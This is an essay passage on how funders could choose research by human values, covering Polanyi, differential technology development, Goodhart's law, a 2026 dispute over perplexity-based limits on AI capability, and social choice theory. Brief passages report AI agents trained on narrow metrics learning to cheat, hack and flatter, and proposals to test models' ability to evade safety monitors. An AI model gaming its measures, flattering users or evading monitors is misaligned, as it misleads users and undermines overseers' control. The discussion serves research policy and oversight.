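He supported this with an episode from his own career. In 1945 the body that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. A year later the society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research, including one for a school of analytical chemistry, but nobody mentioned it to Polanyi, a professor of chemistry at Manchester. The episode shows that one group of eminent scientists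 produced a poor plan that nobody had to follow, which is weak evidence that all such plans must fail.

Polanyi also excluded from his argument the large amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories. In AI, managers at a few companies already direct much of the most expensive work. If central direction wastes specialists' knowledge, it does so whether executives or ministers are in charge. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, thinks that Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science should be taken seriously but that his conclusions should be more moderate.

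A deeper problem is that Polanyi measured success by the advancement of science. The helpers could finish their puzzle quickly even if another puzzle was more worth finishing. Scientists who coordinate perfectly could still ignore a disease that none of them finds interesting. Polanyi regarded the practical benefits of science as incidental. Kitcher thinks this attitude dates from the seventeenth century, when research was a pastime for gentlemen and had little effect on anyone else.

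Kitcher accepts that discovery is unpredictable, but points out that families also plan for an uncertain future and change their plans as they learn more. Informed representatives would not have to demand quick results, because they could learn from past cases that an indirect route is sometimes best. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, for example, studied fruit flies instead of tackling human heredity directly, and his work eventually led to the molecular biology behind much of modern medicine.

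Some directed programmes have also worked. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, estimates that the projects to build the atomic bomb and land on the Moon each brought success forward by a decade or more. He warns that they are poor models because each used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power is a more peaceful example. Governments and companies supported it for years while it was too expensive to compete, and the price of a solar module fell by about 20 per cent each time total shipments doubled. At that rate, a module would cost about 11 per cent of its original price after ten doublings.

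In all these cases the basic science came first. Polanyi's argument is strongest against a planner trying to decide in 1905 which physicist will turn out to be useful, and much weaker against a funder that wants cheaper solar panels, especially if the funder specifies the problem and lets researchers propose solutions.

### Steering early or late

If research is easier to direct once the basic science is known, a funder might prefer to wait. David Collingridge explained the drawback of waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

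Before any nurse had used the model, the clinic team could redesign it in an afternoon, but the team would not yet know whether nurses would trust it too much and stop examining patients carefully. Ten years later the evidence might be clear, but by then the clinics could have cut their staff and trained a generation of nurses to rely on the model.

People who choose research face this dilemma at its early stage, and Sandberg gives some discouraging examples of their foresight. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop stealth aircraft.

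But foresight is sometimes possible. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive long before anyone built one. Sandberg thinks effects are easier to predict when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, as it did here, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. For cases where prediction fails, Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct. The clinics could keep their paper checklist and continue training nurses to use it, so that they could withdraw the model if it caused harm.

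### Protective work first

Differential technology development is a more modest way to direct research. Its supporters want protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they protect against, and do not try to rank all projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea. *Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues, recommends it as a principle for companies and for government and philanthropic funders.

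Protection can take several forms. Engineers can make a dangerous technology itself safer, for example by adding locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They can reduce the harm it does, as seat belts do in a crash, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal. Cryptographers are applying the principle now by developing codes that quantum computers cannot break, before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break current ones.

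The principle requires less agreement than well-ordered science does. Sandberg observes that people often disagree about whether a technology will be good overall, but less often about what would make it safer. For example, people who are excited about quantum computers and people who dread them can both support better encryption.

Directing research by values is harder when the same research speeds up both a danger and the protection against it. If a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the protection in twelve, there will be two years of exposure. A project that brings the danger forward by one year and the protection by three would make both arrive in year nine and close the gap. A project that brings both forward by three years would leave a two-year gap that starts sooner. The funder therefore has to ask which of the two a project speeds up more, even when the project is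 called safety research.

Often nobody can make these estimates with confidence. Some virologists make viruses more transmissible in the laboratory to prepare for natural outbreaks, and experts disagree about whether the knowledge is worth the risk of an accident. Sandberg would put more money into vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses, which help whether the next outbreak is natural or not. He also favours developing ways to make AI safe before AI becomes very powerful. But a method that makes a language model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which may attract more investment in powerful models. Sometimes researchers can't develop the protection first, because they need a working version of the dangerous technology to test it on.

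Another objection is that forgoing dangerous research is pointless because somebody else will do it. Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is a strong version of this claim. He conjectures that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology makes possible, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

Honest mistakes make this more likely. Suppose that a project would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory has an independent probability *p* of wrongly deciding to go ahead. Among *n* laboratories, the chance that at least one does so is

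1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each laboratory independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that a harmful project is worth pursuing, the chance that at least one pursues it is 23 per cent with five laboratories and 64 per cent with twenty. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

History partly supports the objection. In 1996 the US Congress banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but private funders carried on, and some states provided money to keep the research from moving abroad. However, a 1995 international ban on blinding laser weapons has largely held. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. Training the largest AI models needs such facilities, but many companies and governments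 want those models, and a new training method described in a paper can spread without any facilities.

However, the objection is much weaker against changing the order of research than against giving up a technology for good. Even if someone is certain to build a dangerous technology eventually, a five-year delay may be long enough to finish developing protection against it. The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse also favours protective research, because a good project needs only one willing funder. If each of twenty funders has a 5 per cent chance of supporting it, there is again a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

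If others will do the dangerous work at the same speed, a funder that leaves it to them loses little knowledge and can spend the money on protection. The main exception is when the funder would have done the work more carefully than whoever takes its place. Companies in a race often argue that they would be more careful than their competitors, and sometimes they are right. But every company can say this, so a funder should ask for evidence that the company's caution would change the result.

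Most choices between research projects are not about danger. If a funder can afford either the clinic model or a program that helps farmers identify crop diseases, but not both, it needs some way to compare a patient's health with a farmer's harvest. It will learn little from asking which project is more protective.

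## Turning values into criteria for choosing research

Requiring research to serve human values does not help a funder choose between a project to improve patients' health and one to improve farmers' harvests, because both meet the requirement. Almost any applicant can name a value that their project serves. A weapons researcher can point to security, and an advertising researcher to prosperity.

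John P. Nelson makes a similar complaint about AI ethics in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Several scholars see a consensus on principles such as privacy, fairness and the promotion of human values. Nelson objects that promoting human values "means almost nothing on its face", since people value both liberty and equality, and more of one can mean less of the other. He is equally critical of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks prominent people could agree on it because it commits them to so little. This is a little unfair, because a funder could at least infer from the statement that extinction deserves attention on the scale of pandemics, though not which projects to support.

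### What should count

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel set out the main options for what a finished AI system should follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Funders face a similar choice, except that they have to consider a whole population.

Suppose a team proposes speech software for a language with two million speakers, which existing products handle badly. The funder could start with *stated wishes*, which are what people say they want when asked. These are easy to collect, but people may not ask for something they have never seen. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, point out another problem in discussing the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose who should die in imaginary car crashes. The answers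 show what players say they would choose, but that does not mean a car should do the same. Likewise, a poll can show that most people want a project, but the funder still needs a reason to let that preference decide whether to fund it.

*Revealed preferences* are the wants that economists infer from behaviour. If a language's two million speakers use their phones in a more common language, usage records will suggest they are content. But people can choose only among the options they have, and research is supposed to create new ones. Revealed preferences are therefore a poor guide to choosing research, even if they work well for stocking a shop.

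*Informed preferences* are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Kitcher's imaginary representatives choose on this basis. Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so whoever estimates it may substitute their own opinion.

*Interests* are what is good for people whether or not they want it, such as health, education and safety. A funder can often measure them with ordinary statistics, and can include the interests of young children and future generations, who cannot answer surveys. The danger is that officials will override people's wishes in the belief that they know what is good for them.

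*Moral principles* concern what people owe one another. They can protect a small group even when most people would prefer to ignore it, but people disagree about which principles are right. LaCroix and Luccioni use the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander pushes one person off a footbridge to stop it. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by their total consequences, would push. A follower of Kant would refuse, because pushing uses a person merely as a means. Gabriel responded to such disagreements by looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than trying to establish which morality is true.

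### Public values

Nelson prefers to start from what a community already agrees on, which the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls *public values*. In the definition Nelson quotes, public values provide normative consensus about the rights and benefits citizens should and should not have, the principles governments and policies should be based on, and what citizens owe to society, the state and one another. People can share a public value and still disagree about how to achieve it.

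In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90 per cent supported free speech, religious freedom, physical liberty, gender equality, equal access to civil rights, and protection from physical danger. Over 80 per cent supported the protection of minority interests, access to health care, economic opportunity, and privacy.

In a recent book, Bozeman and Nelson propose a list for judging how new technologies affect society:

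- civil liberties
- equal rights
- democratic governance
- the rule of law
- national security
- public safety
- widely shared economic prosperity
- public health
- environmental health

The list would help a funder notice what a proposal leaves out. The speech software team, for example, might have thought about prosperity but not about whether the police could use its recordings to identify speakers. The list would help much less with ranking proposals, because a respondent can support both privacy and access to health care without saying how much privacy they would give up for a better clinic. The agreement also comes from a survey of Americans. If the two million speakers live elsewhere, it does not show what they value, and American national security may even work against their interests.

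### Ten units or one

Suppose the funder can afford only one of two projects. Project A, the speech software, would give each of the 2 million speakers 10 units of benefit. Project B would slightly improve a program in a widely spoken language and give each of its 100 million users 1 unit.

The total benefit is 2 million × 10 = 20 million units for A and 100 million × 1 = 100 million units for B. A funder that wants the largest total should choose B. To choose A, it would have to give a unit of benefit to one of the speakers more than five times the weight of a unit to one of B's users.

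The funder might have good reason to do so if A's speakers are much worse off. But "priority to the worst off" also needs specifying. Under a strict version, the funder helps the worst-off people first, however many others it could help with the money. If those people are A's speakers, it would choose A even if B had a billion users.

A milder version counts each unit for more when the recipient has less. One way to do this is to add up the change in the logarithm of each person's well-being. If each speaker starts with 10 units of well-being and each user of B with 100, the results are

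A: 2 million × ln(20 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.39 million

B: 100 million × ln(101 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.00 million

and A wins. But if the speakers start with 20 units each, A's result falls to about 0.81 million and B wins. Two officials could therefore agree on the principle and the formula, and still choose different projects because they disagree about how poor the speakers are.

Taken literally, the criterion "benefit everyone" rules out both projects because each leaves somebody out, so a funder cannot use it to choose between them. The choice also depends on which kind of value the funder counts.

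| What the funder counts | Project it would probably favour | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stated wishes, counted equally | B | B has fifty times as many users |
| Revealed preferences | B | The speakers have never been able to choose software like A |
| Informed preferences | Unclear | The speakers might want A far more once they had tried it |
| Interests | Depends on the benefit | Access to medical advice matters more than saving a few seconds |
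| Priority to the worst off | A, if its speakers are badly off | A unit counts for more when it goes to someone with less |
| Public values | Unclear | Protecting minorities supports A, while shared prosperity could support either |

### What alignment researchers count

Value alignment researchers try to make AI systems follow human values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 of their papers to find out whether the field had settled what a value is. Abeba Birhane, one of the team, also worked on the close reading of 100 machine learning papers.

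They started with four influential papers on training language models and other AI systems with human feedback. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Two members of the team read each paper and answered a set of questions about it. The table gives the main results and how often the two readers agreed.

| What the paper does | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
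|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Bases values on principles | 9% | 86% |
| Tries to maximise utility, a single score for how much someone prefers an outcome | 87% | 84% |
| Does not refer to a specific group whose values the system should follow | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

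A typical team had a model write two replies to the same request, asked a person or another model to pick the better one, and trained the first model on many such choices. Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who did the rating, usually fewer than 100. In one of the papers, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that their method aligned GPT-3, an early language model, with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense.

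Smart and colleagues think the field has borrowed its picture of people from economics, in which a rational person has a stable set of preferences and acts to satisfy them as fully as possible. They want researchers to learn more from anthropologists, who study values as part of the life of a particular society.

Their sample may overstate how common this borrowing is. All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback, and one has "human preferences" in its title. Papers that cite them are likely to use the same approach, so the 82 per cent describes one large branch of alignment research better than the whole field. The results on finer distinctions are also shaky. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement between readers of about 85 per cent, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70 per cent. Readers agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treated values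 as changing or fixed, or as one thing or many.

The finding that most papers never define values is more reliable, and it matters to funders of this research, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs a £15 million programme of alignment research. A funder that asks for work on human values without defining them may receive studies of which of two replies a few dozen people preferred.

### Vague values

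Suppose the funder of projects A and B decides to support "linguistic inclusion". It could measure this by the number of languages that software supports, or by the share of people who can use software in the language they speak best. A team could do well on the count of languages by producing fifty cheap systems that hardly work, while counting people would always put the smallest languages last. Both measures fit the phrase, so whoever chooses between them makes much of the funding decision.

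Vague values can still become criteria, because people have made equally vague values precise before. Nelson traces American regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to widely shared anger about useless medicines and adulterated food. "Public safety" was no clearer then than "human values" is now, yet officials turned it into rules that a manufacturer could meet or fail to meet. But Nelson also notes that governments regulated medicines, cars and plastics only after serious harm. That harm showed them what to prevent, whereas a funder that chooses research in advance has fewer such cases to learn from.

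Most funders could be more specific about the values they want research to serve. LaCroix and Luccioni want AI researchers to stop trying to measure whether a system is ethical and to state which values they mean and whose they are. A call for proposals could do the same. For example, the criterion "Reduce the time that speakers of these six languages wait for medical advice" names a group and an outcome, so applicants can dispute it and reviewers can apply it.

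### Values with no common scale

A more precise criterion may still leave the funder comparing different kinds of good. Monist philosophers believe that everything valuable is ultimately valuable for one reason, such as the happiness it brings, while pluralists think several things are good in themselves, such as love, knowledge and justice. A pluralist might reject the calculation for projects A and B from the start, because it assumes that every benefit can be converted into the same units.

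The funder can make some comparisons without a common scale. Suppose it scores three medical projects out of ten for health and for privacy:

| Project | Health | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checker | 8 | 6 |
| Appointment planner | 7 | 5 |
| Encrypted records | 3 | 9 |

The symptom checker beats the appointment planner on both counts, so the funder can drop the planner without deciding how much privacy is worth.

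The funder cannot choose between the other two in this way. If a point for privacy counts the same as a point for health, the symptom checker wins 14 to 12. If privacy counts double, the encrypted records win 21 to 20. The funder could avoid weights by setting a minimum score for privacy and then choosing the best remaining project for health, but it would choose the symptom checker with a minimum of 5 and the encrypted records with a minimum of 7. It could also give each value its own budget, but then it would have to decide how large each budget should be.

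A funder can accept that values are plural and still choose between projects. People compare unlike goods whenever they decide between a better-paid job and more time with their children. But numbers alone cannot determine the choice, and the funder should publish its weights or minimum scores so that others can object to them.

### Values that change with the technology

People's opinions of a technology often change once they have used it. Suppose patients tell a funder they would hate to describe their symptoms to a machine, but the funder pays to develop one for clinics anyway. Ten years later the same patients may prefer the machine because it never seems hurried. They may have discovered something they always wanted, or they may have got used to having fewer nurses. The project was a success by their later preferences, even though it was a mistake by the ones they first gave the funder.

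The funder cannot solve this problem by waiting to see what patients later prefer, because its own decision helps shape those preferences. If it had paid to train more nurses instead, the patients might have come to value human contact even more.

Nelson offers a partial answer, arguing that people may quickly change their minds about a new technology but that the values behind their opinions change slowly. Someone may oppose the clinic model at first and later like it, while caring about health and dignity throughout. He therefore wants researchers to look for these lasting values, partly through deliberative methods, in which people learn about an issue and discuss it before deciding.

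This is reasonable, but it makes the first difficulty worse. Values such as health and dignity last because they are general, but that also makes them hard to apply. A precise criterion such as "Patients should speak to a nurse within an hour" is easy to check but could soon be out of date. A funder could state both the lasting value and the precise criterion, and set a date for reviewing the criterion. It should ask people what they have lost as well as whether they are satisfied, since they may be satisfied only because they no longer expect anything better.

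### Measures that become targets

Once a funder has a precise criterion, applicants will try to meet it. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the usual statement of the problem, from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

This can happen without any cheating. Suppose a funder scores many proposals, and the errors in the scores vary as much as the proposals' real quality. The proposals with the highest scores will tend to be those the funder overestimated. If both quality and error follow a bell curve, a proposal that scores 20 points above average will be, on average, only 10 points better than the typical proposal. This gap between score and quality grows as the funder selects for higher scores.

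People also change their work to suit the measure. In AI, a benchmark is a set of test data with a rule for scoring models on it. LaCroix and Luccioni give the example of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images. Researchers would rate a model that improved accuracy by 0.5 per cent after a month of computing above one that improved it by 0.45 per cent after a week. The score doesn't include computing time, so researchers who want a good score have little reason to reduce it.

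The economist Daron Acemoglu sees the same problem inside AI companies. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he blames the training of models to pursue imperfect measures such as user approval and completed tasks. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined areas such as legal work. Success is easier to define within one area, but a funder still has to choose between areas. Simple measures can also be easy to game, as two leading AI companies found when they discussed how to limit AI.

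### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI tried to turn a very general value, that people should stay in control, into a measurable limit. *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argues that this value requires limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested perplexity as a shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Such a limit would directly affect the choice of research, because it would stop laboratories from training some models until they had better safeguards.

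Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one small piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* pieces that really came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*), where *n* = *N*.

If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a random guess among four equally likely pieces. If it gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Lower scores are better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

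OpenAI's chief scientist had already made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of text, and that other methods mainly put this intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would help competitors. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

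Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published his company's loss figures, but had three objections to basing a limit on loss.

His first was that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. It measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

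| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against training models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher.

Kaplan's second objection was that a laboratory could make its loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. His third was that laboratories would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. If so, a limit meant to keep people in control could push research towards methods that make AI harder to control.

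The capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index that outsiders cannot fully verify, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. But OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, so someone tracking only perplexity would have missed it.

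The objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Perplexity also has an advantage over another possible basis for limits, the amount of computing used in training. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, said in a personal comment quoted by Mowshowitz that much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity would capture some of that progress, which a limit on computing would miss. Kaplan agrees that loss is a far better measure of capability than total computing.

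Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories. A developer can game a capability index too, but Kaplan thinks gaming it would cost more than gaming loss. Testing whether a model can evade monitors comes closest to what Altman and Brockman say they care about, because people would struggle to control a system they cannot monitor.

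Better measures would still not determine where to set the limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but Constantin reports that they did not propose an initial limit or say who would enforce it.

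## Combining the values of people who disagree

People disagree about how far AI should exceed human intelligence and which research is worth funding. A funder that wants to follow a society's values therefore has to combine them. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of ways to do this.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a society has no single overall view to discover. Any combined view depends on three earlier choices: whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Baum was writing about AI systems that would learn their ethics from people, but he notes that every method of combining values involves these choices.

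### Whose values count

Suppose a US agency can fund either the speech software, whose two million potential users all live abroad, or a small improvement to a program for English speakers. If the agency consults only Americans, those users' interests count only as much as Americans happen to care about them. Kitcher would include those users in his ideal conversation. An agency that spends taxpayers' money might reasonably give citizens more say, but it could still count foreigners' interests when it estimates a project's benefits.

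Future people can't answer a survey, so someone has to speak for them, which Baum calls measurement by proxy. He thinks this matters a great deal, because future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive now, and people usually care less about the future than about the present. But someone also has to decide how many votes the proxy gets. A proxy with one vote for each future person would win every decision, while a proxy with one vote on a panel of twelve would rarely affect the result.

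Animals can't answer surveys. An agricultural funder might have to choose between an AI system that detects when pigs are in pain and one that lets each worker look after more pigs. If the funder consults only farmers and shoppers, it will learn how much those people care about the pigs' pain, which may be very little. Scientists could watch the animals' behaviour or scan their brains, but Baum warns that they would have to make sweeping assumptions to infer the animals' values from the results.

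A vote can't settle who is entitled to vote, because someone must first decide who votes on that question. Baum gives the example of American women, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Measurement can change the answer just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of discount rates, the yearly percentage by which people mark down future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. At 5 per cent, a benefit of 100 units in fifty years is worth about 9 units today. At −6 per cent it is worth about 2,200, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Some of the variation comes from what the researchers asked about, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how they asked.

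He rightly concludes that following society's values still requires people to make ethical judgements of their own, but those judgements do not always affect the decision. A funder can rank projects with and without counting foreigners, and at several discount rates. If the same project ranks first every time, the funder can support it without settling who has standing.

### Majorities that go in circles

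Suppose a funder has settled whom to ask, and finds three equally large groups with these rankings of three areas of AI research:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group | Safety | Health | Efficiency |
| Health group | Health | Efficiency | Safety |
| Efficiency group | Efficiency | Safety | Health |

Safety beats health by two groups to one, and health beats efficiency by two to one. Yet efficiency beats safety, because the health and efficiency groups both prefer it. Whichever area the funder picks, two thirds of the people would rather have one of the others, even though each group's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

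When there is a cycle, the area held back for the final vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the chair puts safety against health first, safety wins and then loses to efficiency. If the chair starts with health against efficiency, health wins and then loses to safety.

Majority votes usually don't produce a cycle. If three people each ranked three options at random, without ties, the chance of a cycle would be one in 18 (12 of the 216 possible combinations). Real opinions aren't random, so the actual rate could be higher or lower, but a funder that relies on majority votes should decide in advance how it will handle a cycle.

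### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. In 1951 he published a proof that, with three or more options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | How a funder could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people submit | Use the rule only where opinions lie along one scale |
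| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Divide the money without ranking the options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees | Overrule a unanimous preference to protect outsiders |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's preferences always prevail | Let one official or donor decide |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Take account of where options come in the full rankings |

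A private donor who chooses alone violates non-dictatorship. Most public funders would want to satisfy it, and would need a strong reason to overrule everyone they had consulted.

Relaxing the unrestricted domain works well for some questions. Suppose people must choose a low, medium or high budget for safety research, and each person has a favourite and likes the other budgets less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority votes never produce a cycle. The median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other, gets their favourite. This result may not apply to a choice among safety, health and efficiency, because they have no natural order from low to high.

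A funder could instead give up independence and use the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose three reviewers prefer a safety project to a health project, and two prefer the health project. The safety project wins by 3 points to 2. The health team then submits a second, slightly worse version of its proposal, which every reviewer ranks just below the original. The safety project now gets 6 points, two from each of the three reviewers who prefer it. The original health project gets 7, one from each of those three and two from each of the others. The health project wins, although no reviewer has changed their mind about the two original projects.

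AI developers face the same problem when they train a language model on people's choices between replies. They often start by fitting a score to those choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under ideal conditions this score ranks the replies exactly as a Borda count would, so many near-identical replies can distort it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training process as containing a "hidden ballot". A funder could also adopt the Borda count without realizing it, by showing the public random pairs of projects and ranking each project by how often it wins.

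One remedy from this research is to give an option less weight when many others resemble it. A funder could do the same with proposals, but somebody would have to decide how similar two proposals must be to count as copies.

Halpern and colleagues also point out that the Borda count favors options most people find acceptable over options that divide opinion. This would help a funder avoid projects that a large minority hates. But it would also count against unusual projects that half the reviewers love and the other half expect to fail, and some of the best research starts as projects like these.

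A funder that trained a program to copy its reviewers' choices would also risk having it rank one option above another that every reviewer prefers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen when a simple scoring formula is fitted to people's choices. The formula has to use the same few weights for every comparison, and the weights that best fit most comparisons can give the wrong result for one on which everybody agrees.

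### Grades and strength of feeling

Arrow's proof covers only rules that use rankings. If reviewers grade each project as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, an odd-sized panel can rank projects by their median grades and meet versions of all five conditions. Arrow acknowledged in 2012 that grades were outside his theorem. Grades help only if the reviewers mean roughly the same thing by them. If one reviewer calls half of all proposals excellent and another almost never does, a similar impossibility result applies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

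Rankings also don't show how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everybody 2 units of benefit with one that gives half the people 3 units and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but a funder that cares about equality would choose the first if it could tell the two apart. If it asks each person only which of two projects they prefer and the answers split evenly, the public could be almost indifferent or bitterly divided. Under certain assumptions about how people answer, two comparisons from each person are enough to distinguish these cases. A funder that polls the public should therefore ask everyone more than one question.

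### Reviewers who agree on each part

Majority voting can also go wrong when the decision depends on several criteria. Suppose a grant panel funds a project only if it is both useful and safe, and the three reviewers vote as follows:

| Reviewer | Useful? | Safe? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carlos | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

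A majority can find a project useful and a majority can find it safe, while a majority would still reject it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of three judges in a contract case, and *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) gives one of engineers who will use a network protocol only if it is both secure and able to grow.

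A different majority rule would not solve the problem. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that for questions linked in this way, a dictatorship is the only rule that accepts any consistent set of opinions, adopts unanimous ones, decides each question separately and always gives complete and consistent answers.

The panel can give up deciding each question separately. It will fund the project if it votes on usefulness and safety and lets those results determine the decision, but reject the project if it votes only on whether to fund. Voting on the criteria makes the decision easier to explain, because the panel can tell a rejected applicant which criterion the project failed. But here it also means funding a project that two of the three reviewers think has a fatal flaw.

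The better choice depends partly on which mistake is worse. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right about each criterion. The chances that the panel funds a project are then:

| Project | Panel votes on the criteria | Panel votes on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and safe | 80% | 70% |
| Useful but unsafe | 9% | 7% |

A panel that votes on the criteria approves more of the good projects than one that votes on the project itself, but also more of the dangerous ones. For software that plans appointments, the panel should probably vote on the criteria. For research on making viruses more transmissible, it might vote on the project itself and accept losing some good projects.

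Reviewers may also stop answering honestly. Beth thinks the project is useful but unsafe, and she knows that the panel will fund it if members vote on each criterion separately. If she says the project is useless, usefulness fails by two votes to one and the panel rejects the project, as she wanted. The panel will then record a false reason for its decision.

### Dividing a budget

A funder can avoid choosing a single winner by dividing its money. Suppose the three groups want these percentages for safety, health and efficiency:

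- Safety group: 60-20-20
- Health group: 20-60-20
- Efficiency group: 20-20-60

The average gives each area a third. Nobody gets their ideal, but nobody gets nothing.

But averaging rewards groups that exaggerate at the expense of those that answer honestly. If the safety group reports 100-0-0 and the others are honest, safety gets (100 + 20 + 20) ÷ 3, or 46.7 per cent, and the other areas get 26.7 per cent each, which is much closer to what the safety group really wants. If all three groups exaggerate in the same way, each area gets a third again, and the funder has lost its only information about what people want.

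Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, devised a rule that removes this incentive. For each area, the funder lists the percentages that the groups reported and adds invented reports, called phantoms. There is one more phantom than there are groups. The funder then gives each area the median of its list. All the phantoms start at zero and rise together, evenly spaced, until the medians add up to 100 per cent.

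In this example the four phantoms stop at 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. With honest reports, the list for safety is

0, 20, 20, **33.3**, 60, 66.7, 100

and the median is 33.3. If the safety group reports 100 instead of 60, the list becomes

0, 20, 20, **33.3**, 66.7, 100, 100

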